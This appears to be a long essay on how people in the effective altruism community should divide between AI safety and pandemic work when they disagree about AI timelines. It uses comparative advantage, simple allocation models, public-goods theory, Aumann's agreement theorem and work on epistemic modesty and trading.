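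Delaney finds the reasons for short timelines a bit stronger and suggests that people should perhaps plan for the 30th percentile of their forecast, the date by which they think AI has a 30% chance of arriving. With the exponential timelines used earlier, that date is just under two years away for Ines, whose median is three and a half years, and about eleven years away for Martin, whose median is twenty-one. Martin should then give more weight to work that pays off within a decade, but he and Ines would still be planning for very different dates.

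Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives another reason to work on long timelines. If AI takes a long time to arrive, progress will probably be slower once AI research is automated, and people might be able to use a lot of human-level AI labour during that period. The paper also argues that slow strategies, such as outreach to high-school students, are most valuable if timelines are long.

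Long-timeline work also varies in how well it suits a junior person. *Timelines to what?* compares a master's degree with research aimed at long timelines. The degree is fairly flexible and is valuable if transformative AI doesn't arrive before 2029. Researchers aiming at long timelines have to guess at a situation that may be quite different from today's. So a junior researcher acting on long timelines would probably do better to learn general skills than to start work on the problems of 2050.

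All of this is based on judgement, not measurements of impact. One reader of Delaney's essay suggested roughly rating each intervention under each timeline, which would also show which ones are useful under all timelines. Delaney already considers US government policy work useful under all of them.

### Advice for members of a community

80,000 Hours co-founder Benjamin Todd has done much to bring comparative advantage into careers advice. In *How Can We Best Work Together As a Community?*, Todd (2017) argued that people often choose as if nobody else will react, and so miss better arrangements. 80,000 Hours recommends a "portfolio approach", in which people list the best opportunities open to the whole community, work out who would ideally do what, and then look for ways to move toward that allocation.

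Todd's own career is an example. In the early days of 80,000 Hours, he and a colleague, Matt, were each deciding whether to run the organisation or earn money to fund it. Matt could earn much more and Todd seemed better suited to running it, so Todd became chief executive and Matt became one of its largest early donors. This was a very easy case of matching, because there were only two people and two roles, and both people wanted the organisation to succeed.

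Greg Lewis's case is closer to Ines's. Lewis, a doctor, thought AI risk might be the higher priority overall, but he chose public health and biological risk, partly because few others in the community had medical training. Nobody moved into AI safety in return, so this wasn't a swap. We also don't know how much he would have achieved in AI safety, so we can't tell whether the matching did more good.

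Diminishing returns may be a weak reason to specialise in a large field, but 80,000 Hours argues that people also have reason to specialise because some roles make others more productive. Its example has 60 people, 30 like Carlie and 30 like Dave. Each Carlie can do 3 units of direct work or earn $4 for the cause, and each Dave can do 1 unit or earn $2. Each direct worker costs $2. If all the Daves earn money, they can fund all the Carlies, who produce 90 units. If 20 Carlies earn money instead, they can fund the other 40 people, who produce only 60 units. The Daves should therefore be the funders, although each earns half as much as a Carlie could. This result doesn't depend on the group being small.

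As with Carlie and Dave, the advice works only if other people respond. According to 80,000 Hours, this depends on whether they know what is needed, whether they act on it, and how far they agree about what is best. People who radically disagree will probably ignore what you do. This seriously limits the advice here, because people with short and long timelines often disagree about what is best. If Ines stays in virology hoping that Martin will do AI safety, he may go into pandemic work anyway. Her score under the ten-to-one valuations would then fall from 11 to 4.

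Unless a partner has agreed to swap, Ines should therefore choose a cause based on what she can achieve given what others are already doing. Another commenter on talent trading advised people to accept only explicit, two-sided trades. Even those trades need a way to enforce them, since each person would do better by breaking the deal once the other had switched causes.

### Estimating the ratios

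In the crossed case, a ranking is enough to show whether Ines and Martin should swap. They can ask an AI safety organisation and a biosecurity organisation which of the two it would rather hire. If the AI safety organisation prefers Martin and the biosecurity organisation prefers Ines, a swap produces more of both kinds of work.

If both organisations prefer the same person, they need to compare how many times more valuable that person is to each of them than the other candidate. 80,000 Hours suggests asking an employer how large a yearly donation it would accept in place of a particular worker. Suppose the AI safety organisation says $200,000 for Ines and $100,000 for Martin, and the biosecurity organisation says $400,000 and $100,000. Ines is worth twice as much as Martin in AI safety and four times as much in biosecurity, so her comparative advantage is in biosecurity. This holds even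 if a dollar does more good in one field than in the other, because each ratio compares values within one field. Todd warns that organisations may overstate these values, but the ratios stay the same if an organisation overstates everyone's value by the same proportion.

West (2022), in *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at*, thinks the theory of comparative advantage misleads people more often than it helps them. Most people don't know who else would take a job, so West advises them to apply and let the employer compare the applicants. One software engineer replied that he had had little luck with engineering jobs in effective altruism but had won small prizes in its writing contests, and wondered whether his advantage lay in writing.

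People often mistake being better than someone else at a task for having a comparative advantage in it. The exceptional version of Ines would make this mistake if she decided to work on AI safety full-time because she is better at it than Martin.

People also compare themselves with the wrong group. Friends tend to have similar skills, so a skill that is common among them may be rare in the community. The community also changes over time. In an example from the comments on *Comparative advantage in the talent market*, C is 50% better than D at operations and 75% better at research. C goes into operations because it is short of people, but then E joins and is even better at operations, and C can't easily return to research. The choice was doubtful even before E arrived, because C's edge over D was larger in research. Operations was the right place for C only if D's work would have been worth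 more than 1.5 times as much in operations as in research.

Yearly output figures also leave out the time spent retraining. If Ines spends three years learning machine learning, she can expect 2.7 years of work before AI arrives instead of 5. The training is worthwhile only if it makes her more than 1.8 times as productive in AI safety as she would be without it. Martin, with his longer timelines, needs only a 10% improvement to justify three years of training in biology. This strengthens the case for a swap in which both stay in the field they know. But if Ines moved into AI safety five years ago, she may now be as good at it as Martin, and a swap could require both to retrain.

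People may do worse work when they think it is the less important kind. If each person produces 3 units in the work they are better at and 1 in the other, a swap still produces more of both as long as each keeps more than a third of their normal productivity. If the outputs are 3 and 2, each must keep more than two thirds. So motivation matters most when the difference in skill is small.

The evidence on motivation comes from a few people describing their own experience. One commenter works on biological risk because of his comparative advantage, although he thinks AI is the bigger problem. He suspects this is easier than, say, working on animal welfare while thinking AI matters more, because people who care about the far future tend to think both AI and biological risk matter a great deal, and doing very good work instead of the very best may not be discouraging. Yet he had struggled with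 motivation in public health, which he also thought valuable. Another commenter expected the problem to be worse for researchers than for people in operations or software, since much of a researcher's job can be examining the beliefs in question.

Even if Ines is well motivated, she could do the wrong kind of pandemic work for Martin's purposes. Linch notes that people are probably worse at acting on a model they don't believe. Ines might choose stockpiles that are ready in six months, while Martin would rather she started on a treaty that takes ten years, so they would need to agree on the projects as well as the field. Linch leans against using such trades for careers and would prefer that people change their beliefs. A commenter suggests that each side simply give the other's model a 50% chance of being right.

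## When dividing by belief does better than following the consensus

Sorting by belief served Ines and Martin badly because each was better at the other's kind of work. If everyone is equally good at both kinds, only the number of people in each cause matters. Sorting can then do better or worse than following the consensus, depending mostly on how quickly returns diminish and how large the two camps are.

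### A hundred people with equal skills

Suppose a hundred people can each do AI safety or pandemic work, and each cause's output is the square root of the number of people working on it, so four people produce twice as much as one. Fifty of the people have short timelines and put a weight of 0.9 on a unit of AI safety work and 0.1 on a unit of pandemic work. The other fifty have long timelines and put 0.3 on AI safety and 0.7 on pandemic work. The consensus weight on AI safety, the average of the two groups, is 0.6. These figures are invented, and the square root is just a convenient way to model diminishing returns.

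With n people in AI safety, someone who puts a weight of w on it gives the group a score of

w√n + (1 − w)√(100 − n)

For a given w, the best split puts the two workforces in the ratio w² to (1 − w)². At the consensus weight of 0.6, that is 0.36 to 0.16, or about 69 people to 31.

| People in AI safety / pandemic work | Consensus score (0.6) | Short-timeline score (0.9) | Long-timeline score (0.3) |
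|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 (everyone joins the top cause) | 6.0 | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| 50 / 50 (sorting by belief) | 7.07 | 7.07 | 7.07 |
| 69 / 31 (best planned split) | 7.21 | 8.03 | 6.39 |

Judged by the consensus, sorting people by belief is much better than sending everyone into AI safety and slightly worse than the best plan. A group would need 144 members to match the best plan's score if everyone joined AI safety, but 104 if they sorted by belief. Nobody has to organise the sorting. The philosopher Philip Kitcher made the related point that a scientific community may learn more if some of its members pursue the less favoured theory.

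The planner could be a large funder or a careers adviser whom many people listen to. A hundred people would also reach the 69/31 split without a planner if they all accepted the weight of 0.6, could see how many people were in each field, and each joined the field where they would add more.

Sorting requires less information than this. The short-timeline people want 99 people in AI safety and the long-timeline people want about 16, so at 50/50 nobody in either camp wants to switch, and nobody needs an exact count. A planner has to know roughly who is already doing what, and Ord says in the Forethought essay that the full portfolio of work on AI is hard to know. But the planner's estimate can be well off, because any split with 51 to 85 people in AI safety scores higher than 50/50 by the consensus weight.

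Sorting also came this close to the best plan partly by luck. It produced a 50/50 split because the camps were equal in size, regardless of how strongly anyone preferred their cause. If the long-timeline people put a weight of 0.49 on AI safety instead of 0.3, they would all still choose pandemic work, but the consensus weight would be 0.695. The best split would then be 84% on AI safety and 16% on pandemic work, with a score of 7.59. The sorted group would still score 7.07, hardly more than the 6.95 it would get if everyone worked on AI safety.

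The long-timeline people in the original example have a reason to resist the planner's move from 50/50 to 69/31, because by their own weights it lowers the score from 7.07 to 6.39. The plan is therefore not a Pareto improvement on sorting, and they would accept it only if they had adopted the consensus view or received something in return.

The planner's advantage doesn't depend on the truth lying between the two camps' views. Suppose one camp is exactly right but nobody can tell which, so the true weight is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.3. The 69/31 split then scores either 8.03 or 6.39, which again averages 7.21, while the 50/50 split scores 7.07 in both cases. A group that cares only about the average should choose the 69/31 split. A group that is more worried about the bad outcome could reasonably prefer the even split, since its average score is only 2% lower.

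### Working against one's own belief

So far we have assumed that long-timeline people do AI safety work as well as anyone else. Now suppose that people who work against their own belief lose a share c of their output, perhaps because they are less motivated. At a 50/50 split, an extra unit of effort adds the same amount of output in either field. By the consensus weights, moving a long-timeline person into AI safety therefore gains 0.6(1 − c) for every 0.4 it loses. If c is above one third, the gain is smaller than the loss, so the planner should leave everyone where their beliefs put them.

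The threshold is 2 − 1/w, so it rises with the consensus weight w. At a weight of 0.55, sorting is the best plan once the loss reaches 18%, but at 0.7 the loss must reach 57%. A loss below the threshold still reduces what the planner can gain. If c is 0.2 in the original example, about ten people should move instead of nineteen, and the score rises only from 7.07 to 7.10.

An experiment during the 2012 US presidential election gives some idea of how large c might be. Carpenter and Gong (2013), in *Motivating Agents*, asked students about their politics and some weeks later randomly assigned them to stuff and address letters to independent voters in Ohio for the Obama or the Romney campaign. Those working for the candidate they preferred produced 72% more letters than the others, so on average a mismatched worker produced 42% less than a matched one. If people lost that much by doing risk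 work that didn't match their beliefs, dividing them by belief would do better than any plan that moved them to such work.

But a Democrat stuffing envelopes for Romney is working for the other side, and some of the gap came from people who chose not to work at all. Martin thinks AI safety is less urgent than pandemics but doesn't want it to fail, so he is more like the students who cared little about either candidate. Matched workers produced only 23% more than those students, which puts c at about 0.19. At that value, the planner should still move about ten people, for a very small gain.

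Pay also made a large difference. When Carpenter and Gong paid by the letter, mismatched workers produced 86% more and matched workers 13% more. A funder can't easily pay researchers by the result, and clerical work is a poor guide to research, where enthusiasm probably matters more. Some earlier experiments they cite found that believing in the cause had a small effect or no statistically significant one. This leaves c very uncertain for careers, and with a consensus weight of 0.6, c could plausibly be on either side of one third.

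### When a minority makes no difference

Now suppose that ninety people put a weight of 2/3 on AI safety and ten put a weight of 1/3 on it. The ninety want an 80/20 split between AI safety and pandemics, because their weights are in the ratio two to one and the best workforces are in the ratio of the squares, four to one. The group ends up with that split whether the ten all work on pandemics or all work on AI safety, because the majority adjusts. If the ten do pandemic work, the majority sends 80 people to AI safety and ten to pandemics. If the ten do AI safety, the majority sends 70 people to join them and 20 to pandemics.

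A planner would count the minority's opinion. The consensus weight is 0.63, which gives a best split of 75/25. This table shows what happens as the minority grows within a fixed group of a hundred.

| Size of minority | Split reached by sorting | Split a planner would choose |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 / 20 | 75 / 25 |
| 20 | 80 / 20 | 69 / 31 |
| 30 | 70 / 30 | 63 / 37 |
| 40 | 60 / 40 | 57 / 43 |
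| 50 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |

A minority of twenty or fewer has no influence on the split, which its members might not expect, because the majority offsets them by moving its own people out of pandemic work. Beyond twenty, the majority has nobody left there to move, so each new member of the minority changes the split by one. The group doesn't lose much from the minority's lack of influence. With a minority of ten, the consensus score is 7.30 at 80/20 and 7.32 at 75/25.

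Economists found the same effect in charitable giving. A public good benefits everybody no matter who pays for it, and a lower risk of extinction is one example. In *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution*, Warr (1983) considered several people who all give to one public good. If income moves from one of them to another, the first gives less by exactly that amount, the second gives more by the same amount, and the total stays the same. In *On the private provision of public goods*, Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986) generalised the result. A small redistribution among contributors doesn't change the total, but a larger one changes who contributes, and therefore how much the group provides.

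Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2019) explain in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* that the exact offset requires no particular set of preferences. It follows from each contributor choosing the best gift given the others' gifts. It fails if the redistribution involves someone who was giving nothing, or makes a contributor stop giving.

Warr warned that his analysis doesn't extend directly to two or more public goods, and the hundred people have two. Cornes and Itaya (2004) worked out that case in *Models with Two or More Public Goods*. In their simplest example, two people divide a total income of 1. The first wants two dollars spent on good X for every dollar spent on good Y, and the second wants the reverse. As long as the first person has between a ninth and a third of the income, moving income between them doesn't change the total spent on each good, because the second person gives less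 to X as the first gives more. The mix is the one the second person wants. For the totals to stay the same, it is enough that both people give to one of the two goods, as both camps above do with pandemic work.

When the first person has between a third and two thirds of the income, each person gives only to their favourite good, and the mix depends on how the income is divided. This matches the table, where the minority has no effect at first and then changes the split person by person. In this middle range, Cornes and Itaya find that the mix is efficient only if the two incomes are exactly equal. Otherwise, the two could spend the same total on a different mix, compensate whoever lost from the change, and both be better off. The hundred people can't do this within the model, because they give all their working time to the two causes and have nothing left to compensate each other with.

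A laboratory experiment reported in *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision* tested Warr's theorem by unexpectedly moving income between members of a group. The total contributed did not change, as the theorem predicts, but individuals tended to adjust their own contributions by less than predicted. Offsetting may therefore describe a group's behavior better than any one member's.

Among altruists, dividing by belief probably works best for donations. 80,000 Hours' *The value of coordination* points out that a donor who fills a charity's funding gap frees another donor to give elsewhere. Its example is charities that support the effective altruism movement. Once those were fully funded, the next donors would probably give to GiveWell's recommended charities, so an extra gift to the movement's charities would indirectly increase funding for GiveWell's.

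People can't change jobs as easily as donors can redirect money. When Robert Wiblin became a researcher at 80,000 Hours, he left his job as executive director of the Centre for Effective Altruism. A colleague took over that job half-time, which left him less time for the Global Priorities Project, so the project had to look for its own executive director. According to 80,000 Hours, hiring someone else would have avoided two disruptive staff changes. So people do respond to each other's career choices, but the response can be slow and disruptive.

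If the majority doesn't respond at all, the minority's choice matters a great deal. Suppose the ninety all go into AI safety without noticing how crowded it has become. By the consensus weight, the group scores 6.33 if the ten join them and 7.17 if the ten do pandemic work instead.

A member of a small minority should therefore find out whether the majority already works on both causes and moves people between them. If it does, the minority member can take the job they would do best without considering the balance between the causes. For example, a person with long timelines and a talent for AI safety can work on it, knowing that someone from the majority will fill the pandemic job they would otherwise have taken.

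### When sorting does worse

Square-root returns favour sorting because a field's first few people add much more than its last few. With linear returns, the fiftieth person in a cause adds as much as the first, so everyone should join the top cause. That gives a consensus score of 60, against 50 for the even split.

Between these two cases, sorting two equal camps by belief beats putting everyone on the top cause if doubling a field's workforce multiplies its output by less than 1/w, where w is the consensus weight on the top cause. At a weight of 0.6, twice as many people must produce less than 67% more. With square-root returns they produce 41% more, so sorting is clearly better. At a weight of 0.7 the limit is 43%, so sorting is only slightly better.

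The test is harder to pass when other people already work in the field. Suppose each cause also has a hundred outsiders who won't move whatever the group does. If the group sends fifty people to each cause, it adds 2.25 units to both, and if it sends all hundred to AI safety, it adds 4.14 there. The consensus scores the even split at 2.25 and joining the top cause at 2.49, and no planned split scores higher than 2.49. About twenty outsiders in each cause are enough to remove sorting's advantage over joining the top cause.

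For this reason, a community should count everyone who does similar work, including people who have never heard of the community. A hundred people are a tiny addition to the whole of public health, so returns there are close to linear. But the same hundred may be most of the people working on pandemics that could cause extinction, in which case returns could diminish quickly. People outside the community may also be divided very unevenly between the causes, which would favour the cause with fewer people under any method.

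Sorting can also go wrong when one camp is far larger than its arguments justify. People may hold short timelines because of the evidence, or because most of their friends in the city where they live do. Suppose ninety people put a weight of 0.9 on AI safety and ten put 0.3 on it, but someone who judged the arguments without considering how many people held each view would arrive at 0.6. Sorting sends ninety people into AI safety and ten elsewhere, which scores 6.96 using the 0.6 weight. Averaging everyone's opinion equally does even worse. It gives a weight of 0.84, which sends about 96 people into AI safety and scores about 6.7. Taking a consensus fixes the problem only if the group gives less weight to opinions that people have copied from one another.

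People disagree about whether the short-timeline camp is too large. In the Forethought essay, Ord suspects that people who already work on AI may have gone beyond hedging against its early arrival and started to bet on it. One reader replied that most people should focus on short timelines anyway, partly for reasons like Delaney's and partly because AI is more dangerous if it comes soon. Another thought the community was hedging too little, because it does so much non-alignment research that would take too long to be useful if AI came soon. In a later interview with Wiblin, Ord agreed that short-timeline work has special advantages, but he still wanted a balanced portfolio.

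Sorting also doesn't protect against a mistake that both camps make. If neither has thought about nuclear war, nobody will work on it, even if they disagree about AI. The consensus would leave the same gap, so this isn't a reason to prefer the consensus. With only two causes, sorting may even limit the damage. Suppose both camps overrate AI safety by 0.2, so the right average is 0.4 instead of 0.6. The even split from sorting still scores 7.07, but the 69/31 split planned from the consensus falls to 6.66.

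Following the consensus has its clearest advantage when the consensus is a better forecast than either camp's, which can happen when the camps have made different mistakes or know different things. People who still sort by their own forecasts then ignore information available to them. In the original example this makes little difference, because the consensus weight is only 0.6. But a group that pools its evidence properly may end up more confident than the average of its members. If the pooled forecast implies a weight of 0.8, the best split is 94/6, which scores 8.25. Sending everyone into AI safety scores 8.0, while sorting still scores 7.07. With square-root returns and equal camps, sending everyone into the top cause beats sorting whenever the right weight on that cause is above about 0.71.

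### Crossed skills

When each person is better at the other's cause, as Ines and Martin are, the consensus and the work swap lead to the same allocation. A planner with a weight of 0.6 would score the swap at 3.0, both of them doing AI safety at 2.4, and sorting at 1.0. For this pair, any consensus weight between 0.25 and 0.75 favors the swap. Ines and Martin could reach it without calling it a trade, by agreeing to act on their average opinion.

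The result also holds for a hundred people. With fifty like Ines, fifty like Martin and the same square-root returns, sorting scores 7.07 and the swap scores 12.25. A planner using the 0.6 would keep everyone in the swap. Lost motivation wouldn't reverse this. After a 42% loss, like that of the mismatched campaign workers, people would still produce 58% of their normal output, and the swap beats sorting as long as they produce more than a third.

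### Conditions to check

Someone deciding whether a group should sort by belief or follow the consensus can start with these.

- Would twice as many people in a cause produce much less than twice as much? With equal camps and a consensus weight of 0.6, sorting beats joining the top cause if they would produce less than 67% more.
- How many outsiders already do the same work? If they outnumber the group, joining the top cause is probably better than sorting.
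- Did each camp reach its size through evidence, or through recruitment and friendship?
- Do people in the majority change causes when one gets crowded? If they do, a small minority can choose by skill.
- How much output would people lose by working on the cause they think less important? At a consensus weight of 0.6 and with equal camps, a loss of more than a third makes sorting the best plan.
- Would employers in each field rather hire the people who believe in the other cause? If so, the group should consider a swap before anything else.
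- Can anyone see roughly how many people work on each cause, and would others follow their advice? Without such a planner, the realistic alternative to sorting may be everyone joining the top cause.

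## How far to move towards the other person's view

With the exponential timelines from earlier, Ines gives a 63% chance that transformative AI will arrive within five years, and Martin gives 15%. Each thinks the other is honest, well informed and about as good as they are at judging such things. If they treat each other's opinions as evidence, Ines should lower her figure and Martin should raise his, which could remove much of their reason for sorting or trading.

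They don't have to agree completely for this to matter. Suppose each gives some weight to the other's forecast and the rest to their own. The last column below compares how much each values biosecurity relative to AI safety, using the earlier model in which a biosecurity project takes three years to start working.

| Weight each gives to the other's forecast | Ines's chance of AI within five years | Martin's chance | Gap in relative value |
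|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 15% | 26-fold |
| 10% | 58% | 20% | 10-fold |
| 20% | 54% | 25% | 5-fold |
| 50% | 39% | 39% | None |

Even a 10% weight on the other person's forecast cuts the gap by more than half. Ines then expects 5.2 years of protection instead of 2.7, because Martin's forecast includes many more years in which pandemic defences could be useful. If each gives the other's forecast a weight of one eighth, the gap falls below the ninefold difference needed for both to leave their own fields, so at least one of them will stay even without an agreement.

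### Aumann's theorem

The classic argument against lasting disagreement is a theorem that the game theorist Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). If two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities must be equal. A prior is the set of probabilities someone has before seeing any evidence. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, both know that they both know it, and so on. The theorem holds even if the two people have seen completely different evidence and don't show it to each other.

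Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. Two people start out thinking every possible bias is equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. One gets heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. The other gets tails and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

Now suppose each person has four tosses, and neither knows how many the other had. One gets three heads and a tail, the other gets three tails and a head, and they again report 2/3 and 1/3. This time each figure could come from one toss or four, so each person may reasonably trust their own tosses more. They should still move, and Aumann's result implies that if they keep announcing their revised figures, the figures will eventually match. Ines is in a similar position when Martin tells her 2060, since she can't tell from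 the date alone how much evidence he has for it.

Two people can know each other's estimates and still disagree. Aumann gives an example that can be described as a guessing game. A computer picks a number from 1 to 4 at random, and Ines and Martin estimate the chance that it is either 1 or 4. Ines learns only whether the number is in the lower or upper half, and Martin learns only whether it is 4. If the number is 1, Ines's estimate is 1/2 and Martin's is 1/3, and each can work out the other's estimate without hearing it. But Martin can't rule out 3, and if the number were 3, Ines would not know his estimate. The estimates are therefore not common knowledge, and they can stay different. Suppose Martin then announces his 1/3. If the number were 3, Ines would now know it and drop to zero, so when she repeats 1/2, Martin learns that the number is 1 or 2 and moves to 1/2 as well.

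Each of the theorem's assumptions is doubtful for AI timelines. Ines and Martin may have different priors, because people start out with different hunches about how often a technology transforms the world. The economist John Harsanyi argued that only differences in information can justify different probabilities, which would make a common prior part of being rational. Aumann thought his result might count against Harsanyi's view, since people who respect each other do "disagree heartily". He didn't consider this conclusive, because each may suspect the other of a systematic bias.

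Ines may think Martin avoids frightening conclusions, while Martin may think Ines has picked up her views from her friends. These suspicions violate another assumption, that both people reason correctly and know this about each other.

Common knowledge of the estimates is the easiest of the three for two people in a room to arrange, but it is much harder for public forecasters, who often give dates for different milestones. Aumann mentions a practical method, the Delphi technique, in which experts give estimates, see what the group said and revise over several rounds.

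So the theorem doesn't force Ines and Martin to agree. But if they still disagree after comparing figures, a difference in information can't be the whole explanation. Each must at least suspect that the other has a worse prior or reasons less well. Ines also can't dismiss Martin's view because he has read less about AI. He knows she has read more and still isn't persuaded, which is some evidence against her view.

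How far Martin should move towards Ines's view can depend on how she came to it. If she used to expect AI around 2060 and changed her mind after a year of studying AI research, he has good reason to move towards her. If she has expected AI within a few years since she was a teenager, her view probably reflects a different starting point, and he has less reason to move.

### The case for epistemic modesty

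Epistemic modesty means treating your own opinion as one among many. In its strong form, it means giving your own view no more weight than that of any equally competent person, and less than that of people who know more.

The argument for moving to near the midpoint is symmetry. Suppose Ines and Martin have discussed all their evidence and are equally good judges. A stranger who heard only their two figures would have no reason to prefer either, and would settle on something near the midpoint of 39%. Ines has no better reason than the stranger to prefer her own figure, since being hers doesn't make it more accurate. Her 63% already reflects the strength of her arguments, so adjusting upward from the midpoint because of them would count them twice.

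Averaging also cancels errors. If ten people make independent, unbiased estimates, the typical error of their average is about a third of one person's. This benefit shrinks quickly when people share sources. If the correlation between any two people's errors is 0.5, averaging ten opinions is no better than averaging two independent ones. People with short timelines tend to read the same forecasts and talk to each other, as do people with long timelines, so the average of ten people from either group may be little more accurate than one person's estimate.

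Modesty is harder to apply when nobody agrees on who the experts are. Superforecasters have good records in general but badly underestimated recent AI progress. People at AI companies know the technology best, but many of them joined because they already expected it to be important. Ines has to judge for herself how much weight to give each group, which may bring back much of her original disagreement with Martin. Also, many philosophers who study disagreement reject the strong form of modesty, and someone who accepts it should presumably defer to them and reject it too.

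A community would also suffer if its members only deferred to each other, because the average opinion contains information only if somebody has looked at the evidence. If Ines adopts the average before she has thought about AI, she adds no information to it.

### Keeping two beliefs for two purposes

One solution is to track two figures. An independent impression is what someone would believe from their own reading of the evidence. An all-things-considered belief also accounts for what other people think. Ines might say that her independent impression is 63% and her all-things-considered belief is 54%, after giving Martin's forecast a fifth of the weight.

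The impression is the one to report when others want to combine opinions. Suppose a third forecaster, working alone, also arrives at 15%. The average of the three impressions is 31%. But if Martin has already moved to 39% and reports that, the average is 39%, because it counts Ines's opinion one and a half times and Martin's half a time. Treating Cotra and the colleague she deferred to on biological risk as independent sources is the same mistake.

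The impression is also the better guide to research. Ines can build a forecasting model that assumes AI progress will keep speeding up, and see how far the evidence supports it. She can do this while thinking she is quite likely wrong, because other people will learn something from a careful version of her argument even if it fails.

When she chooses a cause, she should use her all-things-considered belief, because a mistake does the same harm whether or not she formed the belief herself. Using it can change her decision. Suppose a year of protection against pandemics is worth 0.1 of a unit of fully relevant AI safety work, and she is equally good at both. If she relies only on her own impression, she chooses AI safety, because biosecurity would have to be worth at least 0.24 of a unit. If she gives Martin's forecast a fifth of the weight, the threshold falls to about 0.08, and she should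 choose biosecurity.

When Ines averages her view with Martin's, she should usually work out what each complete view implies and then average the answers, rather than average the inputs first. Suppose she thinks a safety project has a 60% chance of success and would be worth 100 units if it succeeded, while he thinks it has a 10% chance and would be worth 10. The project is then worth 60 units on her view and 1 on his, which averages to 30.5. Averaging the inputs first gives a 35% chance of 55 units, or about 19. That figure is lower because it partly combines her probability with his value and his probability with her value, and neither of them believes either combination.

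### Acting on the other person's model

Linch suggests epistemic trade for peers who find it too hard to reach a shared belief. The example, from the COVID-19 pandemic, has its own Alice and Bob. Alice thinks the virus spreads mainly through the air, so she believes in masks and thinks handwashing is nearly pointless. She finds handwashing easy, but masks are so burdensome for her that she can wear one properly in only about 70% of the situations where she thinks it's dangerous not to. Bob thinks the virus spreads mainly on surfaces, but he finds masks easy and handwashing burdensome. Linch argues that they will both do better if Alice washes her hands and Bob wears a mask.

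The argument assumes that the two people are about equally reliable and care about the goal to about the same degree. It also assumes that combining their beliefs is harder than explaining to each other what to do. Linch considers the idea of an epistemic peer the weakest part of the argument, because it may have no rigorous definition. Linch gave the core idea only about a 60% chance of being right.

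The commenter who preferred a 50/50 mixture of the two theories pointed out that it would lead Alice and Bob to do exactly the same things. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose each theory implies that the measure it favours is worth 10 units of safety and the other is worth nothing. Measured in the same units, the burden on Alice is 6 for wearing a mask and 1 for washing her hands. If she gives each theory a 50% probability, each measure is worth 5 units to her, so she should wash her hands and not wear a mask. Bob's burdens are the reverse, so he should wear a mask.

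The figures also show that the swap is barely a trade. Alice and Bob live far apart and care only about their own health, so Alice gets nothing from Bob's mask. If she is sure of her own theory, she expects to gain 4 units by wearing a mask and to lose 1 by washing her hands instead. The swap appeals to her only if she already gives Bob's theory some credence. Ines and Martin, by contrast, both want the whole world to be safer, so when Martin works on AI safety, Ines benefits by her own valuation, even if she thinks he is completely wrong about 2060.

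Linch's reason for wanting a partner is that if people could adopt any peer's theory at will, they would all choose the easiest one to follow, and the group would take too little care. A partner willing to adopt your theory in return is a sign that you aren't just choosing the convenient one. Ines faces this temptation too, since she could easily find a respected forecaster whose timelines make virology the right career.

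The commenter also suggested that peers could share a single number and update on it without settling the rest of the argument. This seems a good first step for Ines and Martin, because five minutes spent exchanging probabilities could give them most of the benefit of a much longer debate.

### Why meeting in the middle is unstable

The philosopher Kevin Zollman shows in *The theory of games as a tool for the social epistemologist* (2019) that an agreement to meet in the middle is unstable, even between people who care only about the truth. He imagines two friends, Ann and Bob, who disagree about whether their favourite author will ever finish a series of books. Ann puts the chance at 0.1 and Bob at 0.75. They have run out of arguments, and each cares as much about the other's accuracy as about their own.

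The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, penalises a forecast by the square of its distance from the truth, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Ann believes the chance is 0.1, so she expects any other forecast to receive an extra penalty equal to the square of its distance from 0.1. The average of the two beliefs is 0.425. This is the extra penalty she expects for the two of them together.

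| | Bob keeps 0.75 | Bob moves to 0.425 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann keeps 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| Ann moves to 0.425 | 0.53 | 0.21 |

Ann would rather they both moved than neither did, because this halves the penalty. But whatever Bob does, she expects a lower penalty if she keeps her own belief. Bob reasons the same way, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each refuses to move because they think moving would make the pair less accurate, not out of selfishness.

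Even if they could trust each other, they would have to bargain over which figure to share. Both prefer any shared figure between about 0.29 and 0.56 to keeping their own figures, but Ann wants one near the bottom of that range and Bob wants one near the top. The result also depends on how they measure accuracy. Zollman considers a rule with an added penalty for being on the wrong side of 0.5. Under that rule, someone whose own probability is 0.75 would rather leave a friend at 0.25 than have both move to 0.5.

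Ann and Bob face this dilemma because neither treats the other's opinion as evidence. If Ann accepted the argument from symmetry, she would move towards Bob to be more accurate, without needing a promise from him. So the dilemma is a problem for people who have heard each other out and remain convinced of their own views. They can at least check an agreement about work more easily than one about belief, since Ines can see where Martin works but not what he privately thinks.

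Another of Zollman's examples is closer to a work swap. Two detectives, Diego and Emilia, suspect two gangs. Each detective knows one gang well but is 90% sure that it is innocent, and has no idea whether the other is guilty. Each is therefore more curious about the gang they are worse at investigating.

The detectives' choices depend on how large the difference in skill is. Suppose each cares only about their own accuracy. If their evidence is wrong 20% of the time for the unfamiliar gang and 19% for the familiar one, both investigate the unfamiliar gang, although both would learn slightly more if each investigated the one they knew. If the error rates are 40% and 10%, each chooses the familiar gang without any agreement. At 20% and 7.5%, each will choose the familiar gang if they trust the other to do the same. All three outcomes can also occur when the detectives care about each other's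 accuracy, though at different error rates. As with Ines and Martin, they need an agreement only when the difference in skill is too small to outweigh their beliefs.

### Why a community may want some disagreement

Kitcher used a 1990 model of how scientists divide their labour to argue against putting everyone on the best-supported theory. In a simple example, ten researchers agree that theory A has a 70% chance of being right and theory B has a 30% chance. Anyone who works on the right theory has a 30% chance of proving it, independently of the others. If all ten work on A, the chance that someone succeeds is 68%. If six work on A and four on B, it is 85%.

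The researchers in this example all agree that B is probably wrong, but the best division needs four of them to work on it. Disagreement is one way to get people to work on B, because those who believe in it will do so gladly. Ambition is another. Suppose the first person to prove the right theory wins a prize, and the researchers care only about winning it. If nearly everyone works on A, someone who moves to B is less likely to be working on the right theory but has far less competition. Researchers stop moving when eight are on A and two on B, which gives an 81% chance of success. This is much better than having everyone on A, though it isn't the best division.

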